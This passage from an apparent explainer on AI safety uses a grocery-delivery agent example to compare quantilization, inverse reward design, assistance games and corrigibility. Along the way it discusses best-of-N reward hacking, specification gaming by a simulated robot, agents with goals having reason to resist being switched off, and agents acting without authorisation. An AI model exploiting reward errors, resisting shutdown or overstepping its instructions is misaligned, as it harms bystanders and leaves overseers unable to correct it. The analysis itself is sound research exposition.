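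At *q* = 0.01, the user pays a dime more than under Plan B. If a dollar counts equally for everyone, the best *q* in this example is about 0.02. A designer who didn't know about Plan B couldn't calculate this value, but the table shows that a rough guess would be good enough.

The guarantee depends on randomness. Suppose a designer instead has the agent maximise a score that includes a penalty for unusual plans. *When to use quantilization*, a post on LessWrong, points out that such an agent still tends to settle on a single plan. If that plan has a large hidden harm, the agent causes it every time.

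### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee depends on where the ordinary plans come from. If the designer collects them from other shopping agents' records, and one agent in a hundred already uses Plan B, Plan B makes up the entire top 1%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would then choose it every time.

Harm also adds up across orders. If quantilizers with *q* = 0.01 place 100,000 orders in a city each evening, about ten of those orders will use Plan B. Human shoppers placing the same number of orders would use it about once every ten evenings.

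Quantilizing each step of a plan separately is worse. Suppose 1% of shoppers hold a few spare slots, 1% of those go on to hold dozens, and 1% of those hold all 200, so that still only one shopper in a million holds them all. An agent that takes the top 1% at each step, ranked by where the step leads, will end up at Plan B. The bound is now $1,990, which is a million (100 × 100 × 100) times the ordinary harm. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the costs are independent.

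*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) adds that the guarantee holds only when the effects the objective leaves out can make a plan much worse but not much better. For instance, some human shoppers tip the driver, but the cheapest 1% of orders probably include no tips, so a quantilizer choosing from that 1% would remove a benefit the objective leaves out. If the unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only copying people has any guarantee.

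Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately bad objectives. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although its real task was to stay up and move ahead. The maximiser leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximiser in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but did somewhat worse than it in the other two tasks, including a pinball game that was the only task to which the guarantee applied. It seems that errors in learning from a limited set of demonstrations can matter more than the guarantee.

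### Quantilizing with a language model

A language model trained on human writing is a convenient source of ordinary plans. A simple way to use it is best-of-*N* sampling, which keeps the best of *N* proposed plans. A plan can be kept only if the model proposes it, so the chance of keeping it is at most *N* times its chance of appearing in a single proposal. Best-of-100 therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01.

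The bound gets looser as *N* grows. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger *N* makes it easier to find outputs that exploit errors in the reward model, as Gao and colleagues observed in experiments. Sampling also offers little protection if training an agent to complete tasks has made Plan B common among its proposals.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested an alternative to always picking the highest-scoring action, using models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Each model proposed 75 actions, and the method picked one at random, favouring high scores to an adjustable degree. Without any selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. The better settings raised this by 8–9 percentage points, but a very weak preference for high scores lost most of the gain.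 No setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest rule violations under every type of error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

Building the caution into the model itself is harder. According to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### The stated goal as evidence

A quantilizer accepts its objective but limits how hard it optimises for it. An agent can also doubt that its objective is right. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written objective as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice tests a robot on grass and dirt, and rewards it for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot is later used in a place with lava, it will drive into the lava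 if it follows her objective literally, because the objective doesn't mention lava.

A robot that uses inverse reward design assumes that Alice probably chose an objective that led to good behaviour in the places where she tested it. There was no lava there, so an objective that forbids lava and one that ignores it would have produced the same behaviour, and the robot can't tell from her choice which she meant. It remains unsure about lava but confident about grass, so it plans cautiously and goes around the lava. In simulations, it did so even when the designers had given it no label for lava and it had to work from raw observations.

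The grocery agent could reason in the same way. Suppose its designer tested "minimise the bill" only on orders that held one slot. The agent should then consider two possible goals, one that counts only the bill and one that also counts the neighbours' loss. If *p* is the probability of the second goal, Plan B's expected score is 17.95 − 1,990*p*. The agent prefers Plan A whenever *p* is above 1/39,800, with *p* replacing the earlier weight on the neighbours' loss.

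This depends on what the tests contained. If the agent had used Plan B in testing and the designer, who looked only at receipts, had kept the objective, the agent would conclude that the designer didn't mind Plan B. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also notes that the method needs a starting probability for each possible goal and a feasible way to update it.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models that choose the best of *N* answers. A learned reward is roughly right for typical answers but unreliable for unusual ones, so the method lowers the score of answers whose reward is uncertain. The paper tests the method on maths and reasoning problems, where there are no bystanders to harm.

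### When a question is worth five cents

An agent that is unsure of its goal can also ask a human. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach. The robot is supposed to help the human without copying their desires. If it learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning, it should help them get coffee rather than want coffee itself.

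In their office-supplies example, the human can make two items, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the human and a staple 0.48. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, and the robot might copy this by making 90, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04, but a robot that recognises this as a hint makes 50 of each, worth 50.

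In the grocery case, suppose a user who objects to Plan B gives the neighbours' losses the same weight as their own. If the agent asks first, it can use Plan B when the user approves and Plan A when the user objects.

| Chance that the user objects | Best score without asking | Score with asking, before the cost of the question | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.95 (Plan B) | 17.95 | Nothing |
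| 1 in 100,000 | 17.93 (Plan B) | 17.95 | 2 cents |
| 1 in 39,800 | 17.90 (either) | 17.95 | 5 cents |
| 1 in 2 | 17.90 (Plan A) | 17.925 | 2.5 cents |
| 1 | 17.90 (Plan A) | 17.90 | Nothing |

The question is never worth more than a nickel. If the user values their time at $20 an hour, nine seconds of it is worth a nickel, so even a short question is barely worthwhile. An agent with realistic doubts should choose Plan A. Asking is worth more when the possible gain is larger. If the discount were $20 and the user were as likely to object as not, a question would be worth $10.

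### When the doubt runs out or is misplaced

The main objection is that an agent may become certain too soon. In an assistance game, the agent's conclusion depends on how it thinks people communicate. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that the agent's update depends on the human's whole policy, meaning what the human would have done in other circumstances as well as what they did.

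This matters because the grocery user never mentioned the neighbours. An agent that expects users to list everything they care about will treat the silence as evidence of indifference, while one that expects them to take good manners for granted will learn nothing from it. But Plan B is attractive only if the agent is extremely confident that the user is indifferent. If the agent starts out undecided, silence can make it that confident only if it believes that fewer than about one considerate user in 39,800 would not mention the neighbours.

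Repeated evidence can reduce the doubt more easily. Suppose the agent inherits the records of an older agent that used Plan B on 16 evenings without a complaint. If it assumes that a user who objected would have had a one-in-two chance of complaining each evening, the probability that this user objects falls from one in two to about one in 65,000, and the agent rates Plan B above the alternatives. But the user saw only the receipts, so the lack of complaints was no evidence of whether they objected.

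The agent may also have the wrong list of possible goals. If it is unsure only whether the user prefers cheap or fresh vegetables, it may ask good questions about that preference and still block the district's deliveries.

If the user really doesn't care about the neighbours, an agent that starts out unsure of the user's wishes will learn this and choose Plan B. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. If all 200 households were its principals, it would choose Plan A. But people would then have a reason to exaggerate, for example by claiming that a missed delivery would cost them $10,000. The paper explores discouraging this by having the robot learn from choices in which people lose something by misrepresenting what they want. It is unclear who would make a shopper's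 agent answer to the whole district.

### Staying correctable as the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) suggest training AI systems with the single overriding goal of keeping their principal able to understand, correct and control them. This property is usually called corrigibility. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, proposes an agent that pursues this goal rather than acting on its best guess about what people want.

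Harms argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that corrigibility should be an agent's only goal, because any second goal, such as making paperclips, would give the agent the same reason as the coffee robot to resist being switched off. An agent without a second goal would still run errands, because instructions are one of the ways its principal corrects it. In Harms's example, somebody who wants lunch tells the agent that its designer made a mistake and should have built a corrigible agent that also orders lunch. The agent corrects the mistake by ordering lunch.

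Potham and Harms illustrate the idea with short stories, each labelled as corrigible or not. In these stories, low impact is a consequence of corrigibility. An agent that borrows a dictionary puts it back, because leaving it out might have unexpected effects. An agent that fetches coffee first checks that the cup won't burn anyone and that nobody will be upset at the coffee being moved. A corrigible agent prefers actions that are straightforward, visible and easy to reverse. *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a sympathetic summary of Harms's work, adds that the agent should keep to a local scope. If its user would prefer that people abroad didn't die of malaria, it shouldn't assume that the user wants it to act on this.

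In one story, an agent believes that its principal needs food and that a hungry principal is worse at correcting mistakes, so it buys some of their favourite groceries. Potham and Harms label this not corrigible, because the agent should have suggested the trip and left the decision to the principal. In an assistance game, an agent that was sure the principal wanted food would have had a reason to go.

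A corrigible agent would probably not choose Plan B without asking. The plan is unusual, its effects on the evening are irreversible, and the user can't see them on the receipt. The agent would place an ordinary order or describe the discount and ask. Too many questions would be a nuisance. In another story, the principal complains about trivial reports, and the agent and principal then work out together what is worth an interruption, which five cents presumably would not be.

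### Strangers, near misses and missing tests

A corrigible agent protects strangers only as far as its principal wants it to. In one of the stories, the principal tells the agent to photograph strangers in a public place without their consent, and the corrigible agent sets up the camera. In another, an agent told to shorten waiting times at a clinic gives elderly patients more time because they need it. Potham and Harms label this not corrigible, since nobody told the agent to balance those needs. By the same standard, a corrigible agent would carry out Plan B for a user who understood it and still wanted it.

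Harms accepts this risk and told 80,000 Hours that corrigibility relies on people to make good wishes. As a safeguard, a company could be the principal instead of the user and instruct the agent to refuse users' harmful requests. Potham and Harms also recommend technical limits that block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Such limits would help the neighbours, but they would have to come from outside the agent's single goal. Nayebi's design, by contrast, makes low impact one of five ranked objectives.

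It is also uncertain whether developers could train such an agent. Harms hoped that a nearly corrigible agent would help its developers find and fix its remaining flaws, and so become more corrigible over time. In a November 2025 debate on the podcast Doom Debates, the AI safety researcher Jeremy Gillen agreed that corrigibility was a good target but doubted that finding and patching errors would achieve it. Harms has since become less confident. A later note in *0. CAST*, the introduction to Harms's proposal, says that the attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically". In a November 2025 post, Harms also identifies flaws in the idea that nearly corrigible agents would improve in this way.

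There is little experimental evidence either way. Potham and Harms present a research plan without results. In the interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in late 2025, Harms said that there had been basically no empirical research on corrigibility in this sense and that no benchmark for it existed, although a single researcher could build one. In the closest tests, agents instructed to ask before acting made fewer unauthorised changes but also finished fewer tasks. Those agents had many other goals from their training, so the results are weak evidence about an agent whose only goal is corrigibility.

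### The same order under each remedy

| Agent | If the user would object to Plan B | If the user doesn't care about the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | Plan A or Plan B, depending on where it looks first | The same |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | Plan B about once in 10,000 orders | The same |
| Agent that doubts its goal | Plan A, unless it becomes too sure of itself | Plan B, once it learns this |
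| Agent that only stays correctable | Plan A, or a question | Plan B, if the user approves it |

The quantilizer protects the neighbours even from a user who doesn't care about them, because its restraint comes from the habits of other shoppers. The doubting agent and the correctable agent are better at avoiding what their own user would regret, but both may harm the neighbours if that user is indifferent to them.

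A developer could combine the approaches, for example by having the agent check how many ordinary shoppers would choose its preferred plan and ask the user if fewer than one in a thousand would. Plan B would trigger the question, while most orders would go through without one. To also protect the neighbours from a user who doesn't care about them, the developer would have to make the agent drop such a plan instead of asking. The user would then sometimes miss a clever and harmless saving.
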